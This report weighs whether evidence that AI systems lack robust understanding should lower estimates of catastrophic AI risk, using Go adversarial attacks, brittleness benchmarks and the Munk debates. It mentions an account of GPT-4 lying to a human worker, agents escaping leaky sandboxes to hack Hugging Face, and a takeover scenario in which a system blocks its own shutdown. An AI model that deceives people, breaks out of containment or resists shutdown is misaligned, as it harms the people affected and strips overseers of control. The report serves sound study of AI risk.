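# Whether doubts about machine understanding should lower estimates of catastrophic AI risk

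## What is meant by machine understanding and by catastrophic risk

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems understand anything and about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Some sceptics connect the two disputes. They hold that AI systems match patterns without grasping what the patterns are about, and they conclude that fears of an AI catastrophe are overblown. Others accept much of the premise but reject the conclusion. They argue that a powerful system that understands little might do more damage, or that its shortcomings might only delay the danger. It is hard to judge who is right until the terms are defined, because "understanding" covers at least four different things and a catastrophe could come about in several different ways.

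### A superhuman player with a hole in its game

KataGo, a freely available program for the board game Go, plays well above the level of the best human professionals. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to make KataGo blunder. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet the second program plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. It wins against KataGo by luring it into leaving a large ring of stones open to capture. Human experts who learned this method could beat KataGo consistently without a computer's help.

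The flaw has been hard to fix, although amateurs easily learn the idea the programs are missing. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three fixes: extra training on positions with the dangerous ring, nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. After the nine rounds, a new attacker still won 81% of its games using under 5% of the defender's computing power.

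This weakness may be a reason to fear such a system less, because people found it and can use it to win. It may also be a reason to fear the system more, because the weakness did not show in KataGo's results against strong players, and people entrust important work to machines because of their results. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who is among the best-known people warning of AI catastrophe, co-wrote the 2022 paper, so sceptics are not the only people producing evidence of this kind.

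### Four things called understanding

The standard overview of the debate is *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), by Mitchell and Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting hidden words across enormous quantities of text. The paper reports a 2022 survey that asked 480 language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense"; 51% agreed and 49% did not. This split is less informative than it looks because each respondent could decide what "non-trivial" meant. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) notes that Mitchell and Krakauer offer no definition of their own either.

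"Understanding" can mean a conscious grasp of meaning. The philosopher John Searle gave the classic illustration of this sense in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room, receives slips of paper with Chinese writing on them, and follows a rule book to produce written replies. Readers outside find the replies fluent, but the man understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position.

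Others use "understanding" to mean having concepts grounded in bodily experience. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of the word "tickle". People know what a tickle is because they have bodies, but a language model can use the word correctly without ever having had the sensation. On this view, training on text teaches the form of language without the meaning.

Mitchell and Krakauer put most weight on models that generalise to new cases. They suggest that human understanding rests on concepts, which are compact internal models of things, situations and causes. These let a person predict what will happen and work out what would have happened in other circumstances. They draw a comparison with the move from Ptolemy's epicycles to Newton's gravity. They contrast concepts with what machine-learning researchers call shortcuts. For example, an early language model, BERT, came close to human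 scores on a test that asked which of two statements fitted an argument. Researchers then discovered that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the questions so that these cues no longer worked, BERT did about as well as guessing.

There is also common sense, which can be factual or moral. Factual common sense is everyday knowledge of how things and people behave. Its best-known test in 2026 was the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get the car washed. Many models recommend walking. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured the odds that seven models gave to each answer, and six favoured walking in all six phrasings. Hiding the distance moved all seven towards driving, while changing the stated purpose of the trip had small and inconsistent effects. As the distance varied, the answers changed in much the same way as they did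 for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking a short distance is sensible.

A model can know a relevant fact and still fail to apply it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 1,145 questions in which numbers distract from a plain obstacle, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best model avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. When asked about the obstacle itself, without the distracting task, the models usually produced the relevant fact. The 54.8% figure doesn't show how often models make such errors in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately kept questions that had made a strong model fail.

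Moral common sense is knowing what people would find acceptable. A hospital manager asked to cut waiting times knows, without being told, that turning away the sickest patients is not an acceptable way to do it. Someone can have this knowledge without being motivated by it, as when a swindler knows what his victims would object to and cheats them anyway.

These senses of "understanding" differ in whether they affect behaviour. Searle built his example so that the replies are the same whether or not anyone in the room understands them. Conscious grasp by itself therefore cannot make a system's actions safer or more dangerous, whatever it may imply about how people ought to treat the system. Bodily grounding is an in-between case. A model that has never felt a tickle might write about tickling without error, and the lack of feeling affects risk only if it causes errors somewhere, in which case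 it is a failure to generalise. Generalisation and common sense affect behaviour directly. The useful sense of "understanding" is therefore having concepts and models of the world that still work in unfamiliar situations, and this report uses the word in that sense from here on unless a writer means something else.

Mitchell and Krakauer leave open whether a vast store of statistical correlations could produce abilities equivalent to human understanding. If it could, the difference between those abilities and human understanding would matter philosophically but have very little bearing on estimates of risk. Beliefs about whether a machine consciously understands still affect risk indirectly, because people who think a fluent machine has a mind may trust it with more than they should. Some users of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's simple 1960s chatbot, believed it understood them.

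### Competence, brittleness and jaggedness

Competence is reliably producing a result, whatever goes on inside the system. A system can be competent without having the ability people assume is behind the result. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on questions from a chest X-ray test, with the X-rays removed. On questions held back from training, it outscored the leading image-reading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the questions were written, so it was competent at the test, but that competence would be worthless in a clinic.

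A system is brittle if it fails on cases that differ slightly from those it handles well. How brittle it looks depends heavily on what testers change. *Brittlebench* (2026) alters the prompts of standard tests, and the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning step by step, fell only from 93.02% to 90.64%. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) changed the substance of the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 96.41% on unaltered scientific problems and lost 31.06 percentage points when testers introduced an invalid premise. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored slightly lower on the unaltered problems but lost fewer points.

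Results also depend on the kind of model. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rearranged the text of competition mathematics problems. The closed commercial models mostly held up, but accuracy fell sharply for models whose parameters anyone can download, in some cases to zero on certain rearrangements. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception among the closed models. Its accuracy fell by 52% on average, largely because it declined to answer, so a lower score does not necessarily mean worse reasoning.

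Jaggedness is a system's combination of high ability on some tasks and surprising failure on similar ones. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) credits the researcher Ethan Mollick with the phrase "jagged frontier". A common example comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, yet the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks got only 50.1% right. People get 90.1% right, according to the United Nations University.

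### Catastrophes and the routes to them

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of major institutions. It includes existential risk, the extreme case, which is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people but left civilisation able to recover would be catastrophic but not existential.

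Writers on both sides use the terms loosely. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio appears to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms, and that critics of such warnings are no more careful. They restrict "existential" to extinction. This report follows the philosopher Toby Ord's broader usage, which also includes an unrecoverable collapse or an inescapable dystopia. The difference matters because proof that no machine will ever exterminate humanity would not rule out most possible catastrophes.

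AI might cause a catastrophe in four ways. The most discussed is takeover by a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with what people want. In the version Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct, operators discover that a highly capable system is pursuing a badly specified goal and try to switch it off. The system prevents them because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off.

In cases of misuse, the harmful goal belongs to a person rather than to the AI system. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which scientists took an AI system designed to find therapeutic molecules and had it generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents.

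A system given authority can cause an accident without ill will from anyone. In an example from Asadi and colleagues, a patient's photograph of a skin mark fails to upload, but a model may describe it anyway and suggest melanoma. They found that leading models confidently described absent images more than 60% of the time on average. One false suggestion of melanoma is not a catastrophe, but the same silent error could cause one in a system that controls a power grid or issues military warnings.

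In a gradual loss of human influence, people hand over one decision after another, each for a sensible reason, until they can no longer judge the results or take the decisions back. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a German news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, reports initial findings which suggest that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking. This is an early and modest sign of such a loss, and it is far from established that it amounts to a loss of control over institutions.

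The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, sorts the dangers differently. According to the summary in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, its three groups are malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as the erosion of human autonomy. Malfunctions include both unreliable behaviour and loss of control. That group is too broad for the question of understanding, because a weakness that makes a machine's attempt to gain power fail could also cause an accident.

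### The two Munk debates

The dispute took public form in February 2021, when Russell debated Melanie Mitchell on the podcast of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series on major policy questions. Russell argued for the motion. According to *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), from CHAI, his research centre at Berkeley, it held that the pursuit of "true AI" ranks among the great existential risks of the age. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* reports that much of the exchange was about what the word "intelligence" means.

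By the second debate, ChatGPT had made the subject popular. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) describes a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark spoke for the motion, "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Mitchell and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, spoke against it.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. The voting system broke down in the hall, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* gives the result first announced as 61% to 39%, but a comment below the post corrects this to 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for the opponents. The number of emailed votes is unknown, so a shift this small could easily be noise, and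 almost two thirds of voters still backed the motion.

Von Wendt, who says he favoured Bengio and Tegmark, noticed that the winning pair, LeCun and Mitchell, disagreed. LeCun expected superhuman AI to arrive and engineers to control it, while Mitchell expected machines to remain below human level for a long time.

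## The case that shallow understanding makes catastrophe unlikely

Despite their disagreement in Toronto, LeCun and Mitchell both thought the AI of 2023 too limited to threaten humanity. Their reasoning, parts of which other sceptics share, runs roughly like this:

1. Current AI systems lack robust understanding.
2. Causing a catastrophe requires robust understanding, because the world keeps producing unfamiliar situations and people would fight back.
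3. Nobody is close to supplying the missing understanding.
4. The risk of an AI catastrophe is therefore low for the foreseeable future.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the claim that a catastrophe requires understanding. A Go program works with fixed rules and a fully visible board, but a program trying to seize power would need money, computers and people's cooperation, and would have to hide what it was doing. Once people noticed, they would respond in ways that no training text describes. A system that gets a sum wrong because someone added an irrelevant detail seems unlikely to carry out such a plan for months without exposing it.

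No sceptic sets out the whole argument in this order, though Mitchell has defended each premise at one time or another. LeCun argues mainly that today's systems lack understanding, while Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that no computer will ever match human intelligence. Searle reaches a similar conclusion about risk but means something else by "understanding".

### Mitchell's case

Mitchell's *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019) replies to Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Russell imagines a superintelligent climate system that is asked to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to do so by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell doubts that such a machine could exist, because it would combine the flexibility of a human mind with the speed and precision of a computer and yet lack common sense. She sees human intelligence as a tightly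 integrated system whose emotions, desires and sense of self are inseparable from its reasoning, and she expects any general intelligence to have values. She thinks a generally intelligent machine will take "many decades, if not centuries".

Mitchell drew support from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". A person's neurons carry out elaborate calculations, but the person cannot use those calculations to add up a grocery bill. A thinking machine might have no better access to the arithmetic of its own circuits. If so, a mind with human breadth and machine speed may be impossible. Mitchell admitted she cannot prove this. The limit may also matter less than it seems, because the machine could still run a calculator program, much as people use calculators.

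By 2023 Mitchell was putting more weight on motives. In an interview with the Canadian outlet The Hub before she spoke at the second Munk debate, she said that AI systems have no agency or desires and are tools that people use (Griffiths, 2023). She gave the example of a newspaper report that OpenAI's GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and had lied to the worker. When she looked into it, she found that GPT-4 had no access to the web. A person had asked it how it would solve the puzzle, suggested the hiring site TaskRabbit and typed everything in.

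Mitchell told Griffiths that misuse was the only plausible route to an existential catastrophe, but she did not believe it would lead to one, because she considers society resilient. She expected AI to magnify disinformation and bias and perhaps to disrupt economies, but she did not regard these harms as existential. When Griffiths asked whether people might gradually hand all decisions over to machines, Mitchell said she saw no evidence for it. She said that people do much of the work AI appears to do, and she did not expect AI to become autonomous enough to change that in the near future.

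A recent incident has weakened that last argument. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that a system can now carry out an attack without a person typing in each step, though not that the agents wanted anything. Anyone who argues from a lack of agency therefore has to rely on the absence of motives.

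Mitchell is now more guarded. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, she still holds that a language model has no body, no conception of itself and no desires of its own. She allows that it may contain some kind of world model, but concludes from its strange and inconsistent errors that any such world model is unlike a person's.

Mitchell's discussion of regulation is mainly about metaphors. Some scholars compare AI to writing, the printing press or bureaucracy, and some call it a "normal technology" whose effects will spread gradually. People who think of AI this way might regulate its uses as governments regulate medical devices or car designs. Those who picture an agent that could go "rogue", with a humanlike drive for power, will want more aggressive rules, such as limits on the computing power used for training. Mitchell fairly clearly favors the first view,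 since her closing sentence places AI among "normal" but transformative technologies. But she gives no estimate of catastrophic risk, and she calls for work on AI's "most pressing dangers" without ranking them.

She has also become less definite about timing. In 2019 she wrote of decades or centuries, but in 2026 she doubts that anyone is much closer to predicting AI's future accurately. She recalls two forecasts that were too optimistic. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon said in 1965 that machines would do any human work within twenty years, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that they would outperform radiologists within five. But if experts forecast this badly, their forecasts also give little reason to be confident that understanding is far away.

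### LeCun's case

LeCun states the inference bluntly. In a March interview quoted in *The entire industry is digging the same trench* (Knees and Holtermann, 2026), he said that he does not think language models are intelligent, and so "I don't see them as dangerous."

His evidence comes mostly from the physical world. At a technology summit covered in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he said that language models can pass the bar exam and write code but are "completely useless" with signals such as video or industrial sensor data. He thinks this is why nobody has a fully self-driving car or a household robot. In September, he told a Paris audience that language models are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He prefers a design called JEPA, which builds an internal representation of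 its surroundings and uses it to predict what will happen, instead of predicting words.

LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs to develop models of this kind. In March the company announced about 890 million euros of funding. He has a commercial interest in the view that language models are a dead end, just as the companies selling them have an interest in the opposite view. His venture also makes it awkward for him to argue that what language models lack is far off, since he has raised money to supply it.

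For future systems he makes a different argument. He told Griffiths in 2023 that human-level AI will not emerge by surprise, because engineers will have to build it deliberately. He said they will start with weaker versions that they can run in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer, and switch off. He compared the demand for safety guarantees to asking for safe turbojets in 1930, before anyone had a working design. He also did not expect intelligent machines to seek power. He said that humans, baboons and chimpanzees evolved a drive to dominate because they live in hierarchies, that orangutans lack it, and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines.

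He repeated much of this in Seoul on 12 October 2026. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun said present AI is not smart enough to control humanity and progress is too gradual for an all-powerful system to appear suddenly. He added that, outside mathematics and software development, AI only reproduces knowledge people have accumulated. Software is a large exception, because breaking into computers is a software task.

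The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for his reasoning. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents, because the agents had done exactly what their operators asked and the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He may well be right about the cause. But agents built on language models, which he considers unintelligent, still broke into a real company. By his own account, better containment would have made them harmless. The sandbox is also one of the safeguards he had pointed to in 2023.

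Some of his other remarks fit poorly with the March quotation. He has said that scaled-up language models would be unsafe. In an April lecture, he said that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous" (Brown University, 2026). His confidence seems to depend more on engineers doing their job well than on what machines fail to understand.

### Searle's argument from consciousness

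Searle applied the idea behind his Chinese room to AI risk in "What Your Computer Can't Know" (*New York Review of Books*, 2014). He was reviewing *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that machines much smarter than people could destroy humanity.

Hibbard (2014) quotes the central passages of Searle's argument in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*. Searle grants that appropriate behaviour is enough for many purposes. If a computer can fly an aeroplane or win at chess, it makes no difference that it is unconscious. But he thinks that a malicious superintelligence would need real malice, that real malice requires consciousness, and that computers have none. He concludes that superintelligent computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves" are not a real danger. Levine's summary, *John Searle explains why computers will not become our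 overlords*, notes that people can still do harm by misusing computers, as they can with fire or nuclear reactions.

Searle's conclusion does not follow unless he also shows that a machine without conscious motives cannot behave as if it had them. Yet he accepts that engineers design computers to behave as if they had a psychology, and he finds it easy to imagine a conscious programmer setting robots to kill every human they recognise. Those robots would be lethal without feeling any malice. His remaining objection is about where the deadly aim comes from, but a badly written instruction could produce it as easily as a murderous programmer could.

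Hibbard replies that the danger lies in what a machine does, whether or not it is conscious. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, replies more specifically that Bostrom's scenario requires a machine that is very good at planning and at forming and testing predictions, but does not require it to feel pride, resentment or anything else. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also leaves open whether the machine is conscious.

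A defender of Searle could argue that flexible behaviour requires consciousness, so an unconscious machine would always fail in new situations. This would supply the missing step, but it would also turn a philosophical argument into a prediction about what machines can do, which experiments could refute. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Searle's Chinese room, where the man gives fluent replies although he understands no Chinese.

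Floridi shared Searle's low opinion of computers but drew a different lesson from it. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he called smart technologies "no cleverer than a toaster" but said that they outperform people at more and more tasks. They can do this without understanding anything, he explained, because people have reshaped the world to suit computers. Floridi was not writing about catastrophes, but his point weakens the claim that a catastrophe requires understanding. As a society conducts more of its business through software, a program needs to understand less about the physical and social world to do damage there.

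### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, go further than the other sceptics and claim that human-level AI is impossible. Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. The second edition keeps the core argument of the first (2022), which Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* summarises. According to the review, the argument is that engineers could build a general intelligence only by emulating the kind of system that produces human intelligence. That system, the brain and the rest of the central nervous system, is complex and dynamic. Nobody can model such systems mathematically in a form that would let a computer emulate them, so computers will never have general intelligence.

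The obstacle they describe is one of principle, so more computing power would not remove it. Smith says in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the* (2022) that overcoming it would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus.

One argument holds that machines can never understand as humans do, because engineers would have to emulate the brain, a complex dynamic system that nobody can reproduce exactly. If this is right, the risk of takeover by a machine with human understanding is zero. The weak point is the assumption that engineers must emulate the brain. KataGo outplays every human professional at Go without emulating a professional's brain, and MIRI observes that a jet need not be birdlike. An approximate model can also be good enough for the purpose. Nobody can reproduce the atmosphere exactly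 either, but Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review lists major improvements in weather prediction among AI's achievements.

Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion also does not imply that catastrophic risk is low. Even if no computer ever equals a human being across the board, a system could still be far better than people at finding flaws in software or designing molecules, and someone could use it to cause a catastrophe. They would have to show that only a machine with full human intelligence could do enough harm, and their mathematical argument does not address that.

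### How strong the evidence of brittleness is

The premise that current systems lack robust understanding has much better support. In The Yale Review, Mitchell describes a study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant information to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The kiwis' size doesn't affect the total, which is 190. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse when problems included such additions. Those models are now old, but Wu and colleagues found in 2026 that distracting details still mislead newer ones.

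*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks et al., 2025) tested whether seven models could use the concepts they could define, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but they failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example of a concept they had just defined correctly. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a verse with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that it did not. A person who could explain the scheme that well would rarely make this mistake. The researchers conclude that exams designed for people can mislead when machines take them, because a correct definition is good evidence of understanding only if the test-taker misunderstands concepts in the ways people do.

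Mitchell's group looked for the same problem in visual puzzles in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Yi et al., 2025). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The researchers scored the models' answers and also asked the models to state their rules. When the grids came as text, the best models matched human accuracy, but their rules relied on superficial patterns much more often than people's rules did. When the grids came as images, accuracy dropped sharply, although the models often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' capacity for abstraction with text and possibly understated it with images.

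Some of the gaps concern a system's grasp of its own situation, which a machine would badly need to plot against people. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a public discussion with Mitchell at Princeton, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes playing rock-paper-scissors with chatbots. He lets the chatbot choose first, then picks the winning reply. When he has done this several times and asks how he keeps winning, the chatbot may suggest that he is good at reading robot minds, missing the fact that he sees its choice before making his own. Mitchell traces such failures to a lack of metacognition, the awareness of one's own thinking, and of episodic memory, the memory of one's own experiences. She notes that access to a persistent record can make up for the missing memory, and engineers can provide one.

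Progress on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of grid puzzles similar to those that Mitchell's group used, is evidence against this view. OpenAI's o3 solved 3.0% of the puzzles in May 2025, and the company's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 92.5% in July 2026, so the first score did not reflect a lasting barrier. The newer model may also use shortcuts, so its score does not prove that it has the concepts the designers had in mind. But if shortcuts can solve that many puzzles designed to resist them, sceptics need a further reason to think that shortcuts would fail in a harmful task.

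Individual failures are a poor guide to which weaknesses will last. At Princeton, Narayanan and Mitchell discussed ChatGPT's inability to draw a room without an elephant in it, and Narayanan reported that products released in the previous week seemed to have solved the problem. Mitchell said she now had to update her talk every three days. But a weakness in KataGo's play survived years of attempts to fix it. The evidence supports the claim that current systems are brittle, but gives little reason to think they will stay as brittle.

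### Society's resilience

Mitchell made a separate argument for low risk, based on resilience. She told Griffiths that complex systems can be resilient as well as fragile, and that layers of institutions and technology protect modern societies against sudden shocks. Anyone using AI to destroy humanity would have to get through all of those layers. She also expected governments to regulate AI successfully.

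LeCun also argued in his interview with Griffiths that people with good intentions will have more powerful AI than people with bad ones, because they are more numerous and better funded. His example was social media companies, which use AI heavily to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech. Narayanan applies the same reasoning to hacking. Automated tools have long found weaknesses in software, and they have often helped defenders more than attackers, because developers can use them to find and fix bugs before releasing a program. An essay in Persuasion extends the idea to biology. AI could help someone design a deadly virus, but it could also help others develop a vaccine quickly.

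Society's resilience does not depend on whether machines understand the world. Strong institutions would protect people against a machine that understood it perfectly, as they would against a human terrorist, and a society could be fragile even if every AI system in it were shallow. The two considerations therefore need to be weighed separately. Someone who thinks AI risk is low because society is resilient cannot cite brittle machines as the reason for that judgement, and should not conclude that society has become weaker on learning that AI has become less brittle.

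Defenders' advantage also varies by field. A software company can test its program before anyone attacks it and send a fix to millions of computers in a day. A vaccine must be tested, manufactured and distributed while the virus spreads. More people and money help only if defenders have time to use them. Even in software, the advantage depends on people installing the fixes, and many organisations run old programs for years.

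Mitchell was answering a question about existential risk, and her argument from resilience has considerable force there. People live on every continent, governments keep reserves, and an attacker would have to defeat many independent defences to kill everyone. The argument is weaker against catastrophic risk as a whole, because resilient societies can still suffer catastrophes, as they did in the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed tens of millions of people before societies recovered.

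## The case that the doubts concern when AI becomes capable, not how dangerous it would be

Sceptics claim that nobody is close to giving machines the understanding they lack. That is a forecast about when capable machines will arrive, not what they would do once they existed. Many people who worry about AI accept the forecast, or at least don't object to it, and still worry.

### Chance of arrival and conditional risk

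A simple formula separates the two questions:

probability of catastrophe by a date = probability that dangerous capability arrives by then × conditional risk

"Dangerous capability" means whatever a system must be able to do to cause a catastrophe or help people cause one. Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that AI with that capability exists and people use it.

Suppose someone thinks dangerous capability has a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 and puts conditional risk at 10%. She then reads the studies of brittleness and halves her chance of arrival. She also thinks about the next fifty years, which give researchers time to overcome most obstacles, so the same studies lower her long-run figure only slightly. The numbers are purely illustrative:

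| Period | Her view of the brittleness studies | Chance of arrival | Conditional risk | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | Has not read them | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| By 2035 | Persuaded by them | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Over fifty years | Has not read them | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Over fifty years | Persuaded by them | 85% | 10% | 8.5% |

Her doubts halve the estimated risk for the next decade but lower it by only about a tenth over fifty years. The brittleness studies are therefore much more useful for deciding whether to worry about the 2030s than for judging whether AI threatens humanity at all.

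The example assumes that the doubts do not change conditional risk, but the formula does not require this. A reason to think AI will arrive late may also be a reason to think it will be safer or more dangerous, and much of the disagreement is about which of the two it implies.

### Dates in the Munk debate

Much of the 2023 Munk debate was about when advanced AI would arrive and what kind of AI it would be, though the motion specified neither. Steven Byrnes (2023), an AI safety researcher who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, counts this in *Munk AI debate* among the ways the debaters talked past each other. By his account, Bengio and Tegmark thought superhuman AI might arrive in five to twenty years, in large part because of language models. LeCun accepted similar dates for human-level AI but expected it to come from other research, such as his own. Mitchell expected neither language models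 nor LeCun's research to produce it in the foreseeable future.

Byrnes compares the risk from AI to a giant meteor that astronomers expect to hit the Earth in 2123. Nobody would deny that the meteor was an existential threat just because it was a century away. A commenter on the post objected that several space agencies could check the meteor's path and publish their calculations, whereas no independent groups of similar standing can do this for AI. The objection is fair, but it concerns how anyone could know the size of the risk, and a late danger can still be as severe as an early one.

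Byrnes also thinks nobody should be 99% sure that AI is more than thirty years away from some ability, or 99% sure that it is less. Thirty years before the debate, deep learning was an obscure part of AI, and people boasted about home computers with eight megabytes of memory. He adds that people routinely plan thirty years ahead when they build infrastructure, save for retirement or discuss the climate. Mitchell did not say how long she took the foreseeable future to be. Before the debate, she had told Griffiths that she could not possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years, so it is unclear what she expects during the long period in between.

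In a later forum exchange, someone pointed out to Byrnes that AI could stall for thirty years, as it has stalled before. He agreed that nothing guarantees progress but replied that a guarantee is the wrong threshold. People can have good reason to prepare for something that probably won't happen soon.

Bengio told Griffiths that he did not know when superhuman AI would come and that safety work needed to start immediately "whether it's three years or 30 years". He agreed with the sceptics that the systems of 2023 lacked some ingredients, chiefly the ability to deliberate before acting, and he did not consider GPT-4 dangerous by itself. But many researchers were looking for those ingredients, and he could not rule out that they would find them within a few years. He also pointed to climate change, a slow-moving danger that governments had known about for decades and done little to address.

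Bengio's reply is a good argument for starting work early, but it does not show that conditional risk is high. If conditional risk were one in a billion, the date would hardly matter. Byrnes believes that AI has more than a 10% chance of causing human extinction within fifty years, though he concedes that no tested mathematical model yields such a figure. He argues that people would be right to take an approaching fleet of alien spaceships seriously, even though no tested model covers that either. His analogy is a reason not to set conditional risk at zero, but it gives little help in choosing between 1% and 30%.

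Mitchell also claims that society is resilient and that a general intelligence would have values. These claims concern how dangerous AI would be once it is capable, and they would remain even if that took longer. Byrnes separately disputes the claim about values, arguing that a machine could know what people find acceptable without caring about it. He can fairly say that her evidence of brittleness bears mainly on when AI becomes capable.

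### Language models as one kind of system among several

Much of that evidence is even narrower because it concerns language models. Byrnes agrees with the sceptics about these. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, also from 2023, he says he expects language models to fall short of "transformative AI", meaning AI that would radically change the world. He is annoyed that so many people think this view refutes worries about AI.

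Byrnes gives two examples. The writer Venkatesh Rao argued that a model trained on internet text will not become a powerful agent, though an AI trained with a robot body might. Byrnes doubts that a body is necessary, but he points out that if it is, people will build AI systems with bodies, and Rao should have asked whether those would be dangerous. In the essay "Why I am not an AI doomer", Sarah Constantin agreed that human-level AI is possible, that it would kill everyone by default and that preventing this is technically difficult. She denied only that it would happen soon and through larger language models, so Byrnes thinks she should have chosen another title.

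He partly blames his own side. Researchers who worry about AI often say that they put a probability of 50% or more on something other than language models, and then talk and plan as though language models were the only possibility. Critics understandably think they have answered the worry when they find fault with ChatGPT.

In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to the post saying that he regretted the word "plateau". He pointed out that chess programs keep improving, and each version easily beats the one before it, but they are not going to take over the world. Language models might likewise improve for years at what they do well and remain bad at other things that transformative AI needs. This version of the view is harder to refute with test scores. A rapid rise on a benchmark, such as the one on ARC-AGI-2, shows that language models are still improving, and Byrnes no longer claims that they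 will stop.

To see how the estimate in the example could halve, suppose the 60% chance of arrival by 2035 is made up of 40 percentage points for systems based on language models and 20 for all other systems. Someone persuaded by the brittleness studies might cut the 40 points to 10 but keep the 20, since the studies did not test systems that nobody has built. Her total would then be 30%. To go much lower, she would need a reason to doubt the other systems too.

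In the essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander considers how soon an alternative might appear. He grants for the sake of argument that human-level AI requires a discovery as important as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, or even as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010. He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. In its simplest mathematical form, if the current approach has lasted *a* years, the chance that something replaces it within the next *t* years is *t*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives a 3/12, or 25%, chance of an equally important discovery within three years. For a discovery on the scale of deep learning, which was sixteen years old, the chance reaches 25% after about five years.

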